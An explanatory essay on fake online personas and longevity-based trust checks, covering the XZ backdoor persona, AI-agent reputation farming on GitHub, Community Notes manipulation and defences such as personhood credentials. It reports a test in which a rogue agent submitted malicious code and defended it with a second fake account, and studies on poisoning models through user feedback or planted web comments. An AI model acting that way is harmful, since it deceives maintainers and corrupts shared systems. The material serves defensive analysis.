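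One author, "Ervin B. Hoskins", also benefited from somebody else's record. The Port St. Joe Star, a weekly newspaper in Florida, published his column about the war after receiving it from PeaceVoice, a small organisation that had sent the paper articles for years. The editor, David Adlerstein, told the Post that because he knew PeaceVoice, he hadn't thought he needed to check who the author was. The article had seemed authentic to PeaceVoice's director. Hoskins didn't need to spend years building his own record to reach the paper's readers, one of whom wrote a letter in response.

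Hoskins's other articles would have reassured an editor who checked them. Several had appeared on Daily Kos, an American political site with a community section where anyone can post without prior review. Operators can start a persona's record on such a site and then offer it elsewhere as proof of experience, though nobody has shown that these operators planned it in this order. They were worse at hiding their location. Hoskins was presented as an American freelancer, but X's public information about his account showed a connection from West Asia, and Instagram's showed activity from Iran.

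### False identities with a salary

North Korea's remote workers have to keep up a false identity every working day. They get technology jobs at foreign companies by posing as someone else, often using a real person's stolen details, and much of their pay goes to their government. In July 2025, a US court sentenced Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman, to eight and a half years in prison for helping such workers between October 2020 and October 2023. She kept employers' laptops in her home so the workers would seem to be in the United States. The US Justice Department said the scheme used 68 stolen identities, involved 309 American companies and brought in more than $17 million.

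That is about $55,000 per company on average, but it doesn't show how long any one worker kept a job. Two of the scheme's three years came before ChatGPT, so the scheme didn't depend on a chatbot. The workers mainly needed identity documents, a place in the United States to keep the laptops, and enough technical skill to avoid being fired.

Language models have since made the skill easier to fake. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that North Korean workers were using Claude to pass interviews and then do the work. Some seemed unable to write basic code or professional English without it. Two months earlier, OpenAI had described a deceptive employment scheme by IT workers. A chatbot can't supply the laptop or the documents, so an operator still needs someone like Chapman. The workers are also still people using a model, even if the model does most of what their employers pay for.

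### Agents that collect contributions

Software agents can now build a record that looks like the early part of Jia Tan's, and much faster. In February 2026, the developer Nolan Lawson received an email from "Kai Gritun", a self-described autonomous AI agent, offering to help with a database he maintained. Its profile on GitHub, a site where developers share code, didn't mention that it was an AI.

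Somebody created the Kai Gritun profile on 1 February. Within days, it had proposed 103 changes to 95 projects, which led to 23 recorded changes in 22 of them, according to CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026). Jia Tan, by comparison, waited more than three months for a first accepted patch. Kai Gritun advertised paid help with setting up AI agents, so its owner may only have wanted customers, and nobody found anything malicious in its code. The security company Socket calls the profile's activity "reputation farming" and argues that an attacker could do the same.

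Kai Gritun had earned less trust than the comparison with XZ Utils suggests. Its accepted changes were spread across 22 projects, about one in each, and none of those projects is known to have given it the right to add code on its own. Jia Tan earned that right by helping one tired maintainer with a single project for 14 months. An agent could write the patches faster, but it would still have to wait until a maintainer needed help.

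Agents can imitate the supporting personas too. In a British government security test in July 2026, an agent that had submitted malicious code to a real project used a second fake account to defend the code, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026).

If an agent did nine-tenths of the estimated 1,800 hours of work on Jia Tan, the labour cost would fall from $107,000 to about $11,000, plus the cost of using the model. Whoever ran Jia Tan could evidently afford the higher cost. The saving would matter more to a smaller attacker, or to one who wanted to prepare ten projects and see which became useful.

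Agents also make a contributor's record harder for maintainers to interpret. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026) warns that projects may use AI tools to judge whether a contributor explains changes and responds to reviewers, even though another AI can fake those signs just as easily. *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable* (2026) argues that a contributor's reputation can't fully replace evidence about a particular change. That was already true of Jia Tan, whose earlier work was mostly sound but didn't reveal what was in the February 2024 release.

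### Has a model kept a persona for two years?

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a confirmed case of a persona run mainly by a language model that lasted more than two years. "Bogus Bylines" had reached about 15 months, and Godsin's age is unknown. People ran the older personas, or at least started them. A writer like Dongobada, whose group dates from 2021, could have switched to a model later without anyone outside noticing.

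How much this absence means depends on what the model had to do. ChatGPT became available in November 2022, so an operator who used it to write short posts, with a person checking them, could have had a four-year-old persona by the end of 2026. Investigators have had some chance to find one. They have had almost no chance to find a two-year-old persona that an agent ran with little help, because an operator would have had to start it by December 2024, when agents were much less capable. Investigators would also have to show that the agent ran the persona mostly on its own, which is difficult without a provider's records.

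Even a successful persona of this kind might not be recognizable yet, because its public record would consist of useful patches until it planted its backdoor. If an operator had started one in February 2026, when Kai Gritun appeared, and followed Jia Tan's schedule, the persona would gain the right to add code in April 2027 and plant its backdoor in June 2028.

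## Rules that count only sustained opinion

Jia Tan needed the trust of one maintainer, so one good persona and a few helpers were enough. Other systems act on what many contributors think, and an operator who wants to sway them may need many personas. Such a system can check how old each account is, and it can also use a persistence requirement, which counts an opinion only after it has lasted for a set time. An attacker can pass either check without passing the other, though people easily confuse the two.

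### Old accounts and lasting opinions

Suppose a forum changes a policy only if at least 2,500 accounts call for the change each month for two years, but they need not be the same accounts each month. An operator can satisfy this rule by replacing accounts as the forum removes them. If upkeep is $4 per account per month and the forum removes 20 percent of the accounts each month, the operator opens 500 replacements a month and spends about $247,000 over the two years. Few of the accounts last a year. If the forum instead required 2,500 accounts that had each held the view for two years, the cost at the same removal rate would be about $10.8 million.

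An age check doesn't measure how long an account has held an opinion. Accounts that have discussed gardening since 2024 could all demand the same policy change in one week of 2026, and every one would pass a two-year minimum. The operator could also buy old accounts instead of growing them. At the $20 that one seller asked for an old X account, 2,500 would cost $50,000, if that many were for sale and all of them worked. A persistence requirement makes buying old accounts much less useful, because the buyer still has to wait after the accounts first state the opinion.

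A rule can require both an old account and a lasting opinion. Requiring both may not make the operator wait longer, because a persona that states its opinion from the first day meets both requirements at the same time. But the operator has to know at the start which opinion it will need, and anyone looking for coordination can see the persona express that opinion for two years.

### A threshold of 20 percent

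Suppose a system with 10,000 genuine long-standing contributors acts when 20 percent of accounts at least 24 months old hold a view. If no genuine contributor holds it, an attacker needs 2,500 personas, because the personas also count toward the total and 2,500 is 20 percent of 12,500. These would cost about $4.9 million with human writing, at the earlier price of $1,940 per surviving persona, or $125,000 with a language model, at $50 each. Phone numbers and internet connections would raise these totals to about $5.2 million and $490,000.

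The number falls if some genuine contributors already agree. With N genuine contributors, a share g of them in agreement and a threshold θ, the attacker needs

N(θ − g)/(1 − θ)

personas. The table leaves out phones and connections.

| Genuine contributors who agree | Personas needed | Human writing | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2,500 | $4.85 million | $125,000 |
| 10% | 1,250 | $2.43 million | $62,500 |
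| 15% | 625 | $1.21 million | $31,250 |
| 19% | 125 | $243,000 | $6,250 |

Each real person an attacker persuades means 1.25 fewer fake personas to maintain. When people wrote the posts, that saved about $2,425, so the attacker could spend up to that much persuading someone before faking became cheaper. With a language model it saves $62.50, so the attacker has much less reason to persuade anyone.

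The number of personas needed also depends on turnout. If the system counts only accounts that have expressed a view on the question, and only 1,000 of the 10,000 genuine contributors have done so, 250 personas are enough. An obscure question is therefore much cheaper to capture than a famous one.

A designer might respond by requiring agreement across different groups. Suppose the contributors live in five regions, 2,000 in each, and the rule requires 20 percent agreement in every region. With no genuine support, the attacker still needs 2,500 personas, 500 per region, and having a language model write for five regions costs about the same as for one. The rule raises the number only if genuine support is uneven across regions. If half of one region agrees and nobody elsewhere does, the attacker needs 1,250 personas under a simple 20 percent rule and 2,000 under the regional rule.

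The attacker must also have those personas in the right groups two years ahead, which is harder. An attacker who knows that the system will compare five of 20 groups, but not which five, needs 10,000 personas to cover all 20. That would cost $19.4 million with human writing and $500,000 with a language model. An attacker who prepares only five groups and guesses one of them wrong fails the test.

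### Faking both sides on Community Notes

This protection depends on the groups being hard to predict, and on Community Notes they aren't. X doesn't ask contributors about their politics. It works out from their past ratings who usually disagrees, and a note needs support from both sides. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, tested whether fake accounts could exploit this. The core of the scoring predicts each rating as

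μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n.

Here μ is the average rating, i_u is how generously the contributor tends to rate, and f_u and f_n are the positions of the contributor and the note on a single scale, which typically corresponds to political orientation. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's own helpfulness, which usually has to exceed 0.4 before X shows the note. If only one side likes a note, the positions account for its good ratings and i_n stays low, however many people on that side approve.

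A contributor's position depends entirely on how they have rated other notes. In a simulation, 100 fake accounts each rated 100 existing notes and ended up at positions from −0.4 to 0.4, while real contributors range from about −1 to 1. Schroeder and colleagues had warned that AI swarms could fake a consensus that seems to bridge political divides. The simulated accounts did much of this by rating notes, without a language model writing any posts.

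Selvam and colleagues then calculated how many extra ratings it would take to push real notes over the threshold. Fewer than ten were enough for 7 percent of the notes that scored below the median if the fake accounts stayed between −0.4 and 0.4 on the scale, and for 10.7 percent if they could take any position. None of the notes that the system already classed as unhelpful could reach the threshold with so few.

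They also found that a "not helpful" rating can sometimes raise a note's score, because the system measures a pattern of ratings, which isn't quite the same as agreement. The score is roughly the height of a line fitted through the ratings, measured at the middle of the scale. If everybody near one end likes a note, a single dislike from someone even further out tilts the line and raises it in the middle.

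They put the cost of manipulating one note at $30.50, with $30 for keeping ten accounts with verified phones for a month and 50 cents for casting the ratings. This seems too low for a newcomer, because X requires accounts to be at least six months old. At the earlier estimate of about $30 for a persona of that age, ten would cost about $300, though the operator could use them on many notes.

The experiments used published data rather than the live site and covered only the core of the scoring. X has other defences, such as looking for groups of accounts that rate alike. Social Media Today reports that X treats coordinated ratings as if they all came from one user. During the project, X also began comparing each note's score with one based only on ratings it had requested from contributors. If X sampled 1 percent of contributors, an attacker would need 100 times as many accounts. That figure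 comes from the researchers' cost formula, not from a test against real attackers. Several of the researchers work on Community Notes at X.

X's Community Notes requires opinion to last only a short time. A provisionally helpful note goes through a period of collecting more ratings, and X locks a note's status after two weeks. Someone who wants to control that status only has to keep the note above or below the threshold until then, although their account must be six months old.

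### Voting notes down

Removing a good note may be easier than promoting a bad one. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran X's published code on simulated data with 10,750 raters and 20,000 notes. Some were "bad raters" who marked down helpful notes with a particular political leaning and otherwise behaved normally. When they made up about 20 percent of raters, they suppressed every helpful note they targeted and left the other helpful notes unaffected. If honest raters were polarised or preferred to rate notes from one side, as few as 5 percent bad raters could suppress 90 percent of the targeted notes.

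Bad raters who marked down helpful notes of every kind had to make up only about 12 percent of raters to change the outcomes. The software normally drops raters whose judgments match the final outcome less than two-thirds of the time. Once the bad raters were changing the outcomes, their own judgments started to match, and the filter stopped removing them.

These percentages make the attack sound easier than it would be across all of X. The simulation used real data from about 1.15 million raters, and 5 percent of them is about 58,000 accounts, which would cost $1.7 million at $30 each. But the simulation spread the bad raters' votes across notes at random, whereas a real group can concentrate on the few notes it cares about.

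During the 2024 British election, five accounts worked to protect 84 tweets by the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and other Conservative accounts, according to Indicator's *Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes*. They marked down 97 percent of the corrective notes on those tweets and wrote notes saying that no correction was needed, sometimes in identical words. Not every attempt succeeded, but notes on these tweets disappeared more often than usual. Two of the accounts were active almost exclusively during the election. A check on account age wouldn't have caught that, but a rule that required a longer record of rating might have. Indicator couldn't establish who was behind the accounts, and they may have belonged to five real supporters.

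Campaigns can also use real people instead of fake personas. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes* describes how the owner of a Telegram channel asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to mark down a note on one of his posts. The note was rated helpful in about three hours and lost that rating after about 24. The Tow Center, a journalism research group, found at least 20 similar appeals by this channel and one other. Nobody has shown that the appeal caused the note to disappear, but subscribers who already have old accounts can respond within a day, and the organizer doesn't have to maintain those accounts.

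Notes often lose their status without any known campaign. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) followed 43,782 notes that X had displayed and found that 30.2 percent later disappeared. Raters whose past judgments clashed with the note writer's gave only 7.9 percent of the ratings in the four hours before and after a note appeared. When the researchers removed those raters' later ratings and ran the scoring again, the notes that had disappeared gained the most. The researchers suspect ideological or coordinated voting but can't tell the two apart. The scoring may also have worked as intended in some of these cases, since a system that looks for agreement between opponents is supposed to react when opponents object.

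A longer persistence requirement would have kept many of these short-lived notes from appearing. It would also have delayed the other 70 percent. Truong and colleagues cite an existing average delay of 26 hours, by which time most people who will see a misleading post have seen it.

Generative AI has changed Community Notes less than one might expect, because ratings still decide which notes appear. X has allowed automated notes since July 2025, and eight AI contributors wrote 50.3 percent of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026, according to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*.

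### Users who retrain a chatbot

Some AI systems learn from their users with much less protection. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because exchanges with trolls had led it to post offensive tweets, as *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) recounts. Tay was online so briefly that any check on whether users' opinions lasted must have been short.

Today's providers more often collect users' upvotes and downvotes for a later round of training. In *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues asked whether one ordinary user could exploit this. The user can't write the model's answers, but can get the model to give a false answer some of the time and upvote that answer when it appears. The researchers trained small open models on a mix of simulated feedback of this kind and ordinary feedback.

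After training on 2,000 examples, 200 of them malicious, the main test model became much more likely to accept a made-up animal as real. In multiple-choice questions, it picked the false description 5 percent of the time before and 51 to 65 percent after, depending on the version of the attack. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a provider who checked only that score wouldn't have noticed the change.

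The number of malicious examples mattered more than their share. In a test with fake financial news, the model chose the false answer 34 percent of the time without any malicious feedback. With 100 malicious examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, it did so 73 percent of the time. Under the 20 percent rule described earlier, an attacker would need 2,500 personas among 10,000 genuine contributors. The test had no such threshold, and one account could in principle have supplied all 100 ratings. Even if a provider accepted only one rating from each two-year-old account, 100 personas would cost about $5,000 at the language-model price.

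The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words, which is how most people use a chatbot. With 200 malicious examples, it went back to its original answers about the animal and the financial news, but 60 percent of its coding solutions still contained insecure code. Even when half of 10,000 examples were malicious, it gave false answers only 16 percent of the time. A second training method produced false answers to 11 percent of multiple-choice questions and 5 percent of open ones. The researchers call this comparable to their main results, though it looks much weaker. They couldn't test whatever safeguards commercial providers use.

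### Text planted for crawlers

An attacker can try to reach a model earlier, by planting comments on web pages that developers collect to train it. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often such a comment would end up in the training data. They found comment sections on 3.4 percent of about 182,000 crawled pages. In simulations, 71.9 percent of planted comments survived when software extracted the text, and 5.5 percent of those pages then passed the quality filters. Multiplying the three rates gives about 0.13 percent of crawled pages.

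In earlier research, Souly and colleagues found that about 250 documents could plant a backdoor, a hidden response to a particular trigger, in a model. At a success rate of 0.13 percent, getting 250 pages into the data would mean trying about 190,000. That is feasible with automated commenting, but the estimate assumes that every page with a comment section accepts the comment and that no moderator deletes it before the crawler arrives.

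It is also less clear that planted comments can change a model's apparent opinions. Graf and colleagues trained small models on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. The models came to favour the same company, but later training to follow instructions removed most of the effect. The smallest model kept about 40 percent of the effect, and one roughly ten times larger kept less than 15 percent.

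Some operators may be trying this already. Schroeder and colleagues point to the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of websites that are awkward to read and get few visitors. They infer that the network is aimed mainly at the crawlers that collect text for language models. That is plausible, but it doesn't show how much of the text any model has absorbed.

Neither kind of planted text needs an old account. Requiring text to stay up for a long time might not help much, because a comment on a neglected page can remain there for years without upkeep. Text that has lasted is weaker evidence of a sustained opinion than a series of posts expressing that opinion from one account over time.

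### Waiting for values to change

An AI system meant to act on human values also has to decide how quickly to follow changes in them. *ProgressGym* (2024) warns that current training methods could lock in today's moral blind spots. It proposes tests of whether a system can track changing values, anticipate moral progress and manage how human and AI values influence each other. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) is more concerned with interference. One of its six criteria for the values a system is trained on is robustness, meaning that a resourceful outsider should find them hard to influence.

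An AI could pursue both aims by revising its picture of human values only after a change has proved lasting and broad. None of the deployed systems described here is documented as doing this. Community Notes looks for broad agreement, but only to choose notes. The threat to such a rule is therefore inferred from attacks on other systems and from the cost of personas.

If the rule followed the same accounts throughout, requiring five years instead of two would raise the cost of the 2,500 personas from $125,000 to about $1.1 million, assuming platforms still removed 5 percent a month. But it would delay genuine moral change by just as long. *ProgressGym* gives the abolition of slavery as an example of moral progress, and a system that waited for support in every region would have let slaveholding regions hold abolition back.

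Requiring agreement in every region can also make it cheaper to block a change. Suppose 25 percent of genuine contributors in each of the five regions agree with a change. An attacker could block it by adding personas that never mention it, since these would lower the percentage who agree. This would take just over 2,500 personas under the simple 20 percent rule, but only just over 500 in a single region under the regional rule, costing about $25,000.

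## Making longevity checks costly again

A site can make fake personas more expensive by making everyone wait longer. In the earlier example, setup cost 50 cents, upkeep cost $1 a month, and 5 percent of personas were removed each month, so each one that reached 24 months cost about $50. Requiring 48 months raises the cost to about $220. Keeping the 24-month rule and doubling the removal rate to 10 percent raises it only to about $122.

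The two changes leave almost the same share of personas alive, with about 8.5 percent lasting four years at the lower removal rate and 8 percent lasting two years at the higher one. The longer wait costs the operator more because the average persona needs upkeep for about 18 months instead of nine, but it shuts out every honest newcomer for four years. To reach $220 without a longer wait, the site would have to remove about 13 percent of personas a month.

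| Change | Cost per surviving persona | Burden on honest users |
|---|---|---|
| None | $50 | Two-year wait |
| Required age of 48 months | $220 | Four-year wait |
| Removal rate of 10% | $122 | More wrongful suspensions |
| Upkeep of $2 a month | $99 | Regular work or repeated checks |
| Setup cost of $5 | $66 | One fee or proof at the start |

At 5 percent removal, a defence that charges the operator every month adds about 14 times as much to the price as one that charges the same amount once.

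The longer wait loses its advantage over faster removal if the accounts sit idle. An idle account costs about $5.90 to keep for 48 months at 5 percent removal, and about $6.30 to keep for 24 months at 10 percent. Sellers of aged accounts keep idle accounts, so faster removal would raise their costs at least as much as a four-year rule would.

Removing personas faster also harms some honest users. Suppose a site has 1 million honest accounts and 10,000 personas, and a stricter detector catches an extra 500 personas a month. If it also suspends one in 1,000 honest accounts each month, that is 1,000 honest accounts, twice the number of extra personas caught. Over two years, each honest user would have a 2.4 percent chance of losing an account. The harm is smaller if the site asks for proof that a suspicious account is genuine before suspending it, but then the site has to decide what counts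 as proof.

### Using up other people's time

Language models made long records easy to fake partly because one computer can write for hundreds of personas at once. It can't similarly increase the attention trusted members have to give, so a site can require some of that attention for each new account.

One way is to have trusted members vouch for newcomers. SybilGuard, a defence by Yu and colleagues, assumes that an attacker can invent any number of identities but can get few honest people to trust them. The invented identities then have only a few links to everybody else, which limits how many of them the system accepts.

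Douceur showed how attackers can use accepted identities to vouch for more, so a site would have to ration vouching. Suppose each member can vouch for two people a year. Ten infiltrators could become 90 after two years if new members can vouch immediately, but only 50 if new members have to wait two years first. Vouching also leaves a record of who let whom in, so investigators who expose one persona have a list of others to check.

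Honest people who know no members can't join these systems. Trust may also be easier to fake than it was when Yu and colleagues wrote, because a model can keep up many friendships at once. These systems have also stayed small. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Personhood credentials* that Proof of Humanity, where existing members vouch for new ones, had roughly 17,000 members in 2022, and that Idena had several thousand in April of that year. Idena has everybody solve puzzles at the same set time, which comes close to Douceur's condition that all identities pass their checks together, but people have to be free at that hour.

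A site can also count only contributions that someone else has reviewed. If an account needs 50 accepted contributions and each takes ten minutes to review, reviewers spend more than eight hours on that account. A hundred personas would take over 800 hours, however quickly a model wrote their contributions. But the reviewers are often volunteers, and each honest newcomer needs the same eight hours. A project could limit how many unreviewed contributions a newcomer may have open, which would slow an agent like Kai Gritun but hardly affect a person who sends one patch a week.

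Work that others have checked at least benefits the community, but as the Jia Tan case showed, it can't reveal what a contributor intends to do later.

### Standing that lapses

Most longevity checks treat an account's record as permanent, so an operator can build or buy the record once and then use it for something else. A site could instead let an account's standing expire when the account becomes inactive, or review that standing when the account changes its name, subject or behaviour.

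Making accounts lose standing when they stop posting would matter most for idle accounts. An idle account that survives two years costs its operator about $1.71, but the cost would rise to about $50 if the account had to post every month to keep its standing. A person who stops posting because of an illness or a new baby would lose standing too, so the site would need an easy way to restore it.

If re-examination restarts the two-year clock when an account changes its name, the buyer of a $20 account has to wait two years or keep playing the previous owner's character. The number of cases looks manageable. The rate that Cuevas and colleagues found implies that about 170,000 of the YouTube channels in their index change identity every three months. Reviewing them at five minutes each would occupy about 27 full-time workers. Finding the cases automatically is harder, since the repurposing detector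 that Elmas and colleagues built raised many false alarms.

People also change names when they marry, divorce or change gender, and may not want to explain why to a website. Adler and colleagues warn that the fear of losing access after such a change can be a burden, even if people can regain it. A milder rule would keep the account open and suspend only its extra rights until someone had reviewed the case.

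Meta has announced no such provision for its new badge for real people. According to Meta's *Introducing Facebook Verified* (2026), a user records a short video selfie, which the company compares with the user's existing profile photos. The badge is free for eligible adults in good standing, and Meta promises that "you verify once, and the badge travels with you across Facebook". Babbs and Stewardson (2026), in *Meta’s new “Facebook Verified” badge*, found no mention of later checks, either at regular intervals or after a profile changes. If there are none, a verified account could keep its badge after being sold. They also point out that the user supplies both the video and the photos, so it's unclear what would stop an operator who had generated both.

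### Random audits

A site could also pick accounts at random and examine them closely. No platform discussed here has published results from such audits, so the figures below are based on assumptions.

A site that removes 5 percent of fake personas a month would have to audit about 6.6 percent of its accounts every month to raise that to 10 percent, if audits catch 80 percent of the personas they examine. An honest member would face an audit about every 15 months, which seems excessive for a hobby forum.

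A site can audit far fewer people if it only wants to know whether an apparent majority or a sudden demand is genuine. In the earlier example, 2,500 personas made up 20 percent of a system's accounts, and no genuine contributor shared their opinion. If the site audited 50 supporters of that opinion at random, about 40 would fail an audit that catches four personas in five, and about ten would fail one that catches only one in five. If the supporters were honest and the audit wrongly failed 1 percent of them, a sample of 50 would usually contain one failure or none. Even a fairly poor audit can therefore expose a large fake movement, although it can't show which of the remaining accounts are fake.

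The audit still has to test something a model can't fake. An interview by text would be nearly useless. Adler and colleagues note that AI-generated avatars can increasingly perform the movements required in a live video check. Some honest people would also refuse to take part, and the site couldn't easily tell them from operators who were abandoning a persona.

### Phone numbers and papers

Governments can raise the cost of personas without the platforms' help by regulating SIM cards. University of Cambridge researchers, who compiled the price index, argue that this could discourage online manipulation. In April 2025, Britain became the first country in Europe to pass a law against SIM farms, which hold thousands of cards to receive verification codes in bulk.

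Such rules mostly hurt operators who use up accounts quickly. Raising the setup cost from 50 cents to $5 makes a disposable account ten times as expensive but adds only about $15 to the cost of a two-year persona. The rules would hurt patient operators more if platforms asked for a new code sent to the same number every few months. Keeping a number available for $1 a month would add $48.50 to the cost of a two-year persona. But people with prepaid phones often change numbers and could lose their accounts.

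National rules are also easy to avoid when an account registered in one country can be used in another. Russia banned registering accounts on behalf of others, and by September 2025 sellers had stopped offering Russian verifications. But sellers operating from Russia still offered verifications for other countries, according to the Cambridge researchers. A strict national rule probably protects WhatsApp and Telegram users best, because a foreign number is visible on those apps.

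Rules that require photo identification for a SIM card have more serious drawbacks. Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that around 850 million people have no official identity document, and refugees may struggle to get or keep one. People who do have papers lose some anonymity because the phone company holds a record connecting their number to their name, which a dissident may reasonably fear more than fake accounts.

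Britain's Online Safety Act leaves verification optional for users. Babbs and Stewardson explain that the largest platforms must offer users a way to verify their identity and let adults filter out unverified accounts. People can stay anonymous, but they may lose much of their audience if many readers use the filter. The regulator, Ofcom, put Facebook in the category with these duties in July 2026 and published draft guidance. Babbs and Stewardson complain that the guidance gives platforms so much freedom that Facebook Verified would arguably satisfy many parts of it.

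### Showing where an account comes from

In November 2025, X began showing readers more of each account's past on a page called "About this account". The page gives the date the account joined and the country or region where it is based. According to Indicator, the page also shows how many times the account has changed its username and whether it connects through the web or a particular country's app store.

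Readers quickly used the page to find political accounts that posed as American but were run from other countries, and networks of accounts in the names of attractive young women. A label like this lets thousands of readers look for inconsistencies, which may raise the removal rate. It can also raise the cost of upkeep, because an operator needs a connection that appears to come from the right country. If that connection cost $2 a month, it would add $97 to the cost of a two-year persona.

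But the location is often wrong. Fortune (2025) reported that the page placed the author Hank Green in Japan. NDTV described a Canadian whose account appeared American, apparently because of the satellite internet service Starlink. X's head of product, Nikita Bier, blamed an older database process for some of the errors, according to Social Media Today. Outlook Business' *X Rolls Out 'About this account' Feature* adds that he acknowledged problems with older accounts, which are the ones a longevity check favours.

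A correct location label can mislead readers too. Fortune found no evidence connecting the newly exposed accounts to foreign governments, and an American who opened an account on holiday could look foreign. The Cambridge researchers say many sellers also offer ways around these labels.

This feature may do the most harm to honest users who have fled abroad. Human Rights Watch's *X’s Location Disclosure Undermines User Safety* (2025) says users can show a region instead of a country but apparently can't hide their location altogether. It warns that this could endanger exiled journalists and activists, and notes that X hasn't said whether it assessed the risk beforehand.

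Showing the count of username changes seems better than showing the location. The count reveals much less about the owner, doesn't depend on guessing where a connection comes from, and shows a change that buyers of old accounts often make. The buyer who renamed a romantic poetry account "Vote and Fraud" could delete the old tweets, but couldn't have deleted such a count.

### One credential for each person

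None of the measures so far directly stops one person from keeping many accounts. Adler and colleagues propose a "personhood credential" that would. An issuer must give each person at most one credential, and nobody must be able to use it to trace that person's activity from one site to another.

The issuer, which might be a government, has to check the person in some physical way, such as through an office visit or by looking at a document. The person keeps the credential on a phone. When they join a site, the phone proves that it holds a valid credential without revealing which one, and gives the site a pseudonym. The same credential always produces the same pseudonym on that site, so the site can detect a second registration. It produces a different pseudonym on every other site, and even a site and an issuer working together can't link the pseudonyms. This is close to the once-per-community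 pseudonym that Friedman and Resnick preferred.

The limit is looser if a site accepts several issuers. With five, one person could hold five accounts, still far fewer than the 300 profiles per operator that Team Jorge boasted of. A credential also doesn't show who writes the posts. Adler and colleagues concede that a site may struggle to tell when somebody has signed up in person and then handed the account to an AI.

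An operator could therefore rent credentials from real people. Suppose each credential costs $40, and the site permanently bars it when removing the persona that uses it. The operator then needs 3.4 credentials for each persona that lasts two years, so the price of that persona rises from $50 to about $185. A four-year age rule would raise the price more.

Recruiting that many people may be harder than paying them. An operator who wanted 2,500 surviving personas would need about 8,560 recruits over the two years. If each had a one in 1,000 chance of telling a reporter or the platform, the chance that all of them kept quiet would be about one in 5,000. Language models let operators do without hundreds of writers who might talk, but credentials would make them depend on other people again. Operators could reduce that risk by using intermediaries or stolen credentials. Recruits could also rent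 out one credential for use on several sites, which would spread the cost.

Schroeder and colleagues support stronger proof of origin but say proof of humanity alone is "no panacea", because millions of people lack identity documents, biometric checks threaten privacy and thieves can hijack verified accounts. They would prioritize regulating the market that sells fake engagement and influence campaigns.

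Adler and colleagues favour credentials but raise several objections to them. People may speak less freely if they don't believe the privacy promises, and readers may dismiss anyone without a credential. A hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents. An issuer could also create fraudulent credentials for itself and use them to pass off fake people as real. Having several issuers and outside audits would reduce these dangers, although more issuers would also allow more accounts per person.

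Private issuers also have power over the people who use their credentials. Larkin and DiResta (2026) warn in *A Landscape Survey of Private Digital Credentials* that people may need credentials from several companies, any of which could fail and force its users to find a replacement. Some of these companies also collect biometric data with little clear oversight. Estonia's national system lets citizens see who looked at their data, when and why, which is a useful safeguard.

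The largest attempt so far is World, co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, which gives people a World ID after a device called the Orb scans their irises. According to Biometric Update's *World ID makes case for enterprise-scale authentication, but some aren’t buying it*, 18 million people had done this by spring 2026, up from the 6 million sign-ups World announced in July 2024. Zoom, Tinder and DocuSign had agreed to use it. But World had faced bans or regulatory action in places including Spain, Brazil, Kenya and South Korea. Matt Moynahan, who runs another security company, criticised it for checking a person only once and for building its network by giving people cryptocurrency.

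World has since concentrated on business customers. Biometric Update's *World shifts from crypto identity experiment to enterprise proof-of-humanity* reports that World laid off staff, planned to shrink its operations in most countries and would charge apps that verify users. The article also mentions 450 million users, which doesn't fit the 18 million iris scans. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) reports that in October World launched tools for banks that combine World ID with checks on AI agents. A social platform that made World ID compulsory today would exclude nearly everybody, so for now World ID can only be one option among several.

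### What platforms changed in 2026

Most of the platforms' new measures are designed to detect automation. In early 2026, after many people had connected AI agents to their accounts, X began looking for accounts with no confirmed human use of its interface. Podmoskovye Segodnya, a regional Russian news outlet, reported that restrictions could also reach connected accounts, but that X would allow agents using its official tools.

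Reddit followed in March, a few weeks after its smaller rival Digg closed its app. Jacobs, in *Reddit cracks down on bots with new labels and human verification*, says Digg blamed a surge of bots it couldn't control. Reddit now labels permitted automated accounts and may ask a suspicious account to show that a person is behind it. Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reports that the first checks would use Face ID or passkeys (login keys stored on a device) and that Reddit was considering World ID. Reddit prefers outside services that never learn a person's Reddit username, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026).

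In September, Instagram said it would recommend AI-generated influencers less often if they didn't disclose that they were AI-generated (Clarke, 2026, *Instagram Cracks Down on AI Influencers That Pretend to Be Real*). This gives honest creators a reason to label their artificial characters, but an operator whose persona depends on passing as real is unlikely to do so.

X added its own checks for human users in October. *X adds liveness check to counter bots* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that accounts suspected of automation must provide a selfie video or use Face ID or Touch ID, and that X would soon accept a wave at the camera.

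These checks may stop software that runs unattended, but they do much less against an operator who is willing to help it pass them. Suppose each of 300 personas gets one check a month and a worker needs two minutes to pass it. That is ten hours' work a month, or $50 at $5 an hour, and it adds only about $4 to the cost of a two-year persona. The cost would be much higher if the platform compared faces and refused to accept the same one for 300 accounts. Neither X nor Reddit is reported to do this, and Babbs and Stewardson found no stated limit on how many accounts one face can verify on Facebook. A passkey or fingerprint shows only that somebody unlocked a device, and the same person can unlock it again for the next account.

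Reddit's refusal to identify its users is a reasonable way to protect people who discuss illness or abuse there, but it makes this gap hard to close without something like a personhood credential. Reddit also doesn't plan to ban AI-written posts by real people, so a worker who pastes in a model's comments would pass the check legitimately.

In late October, Reddit announced that people would have to log in even to read the site, partly to limit scraping and automated traffic, according to Slashdot's *Reddit Will Force Everyone to Log In* (2026). The login requirement could make it harder for outsiders to collect old posts, which researchers have used to find networks of fake accounts that Reddit had missed.
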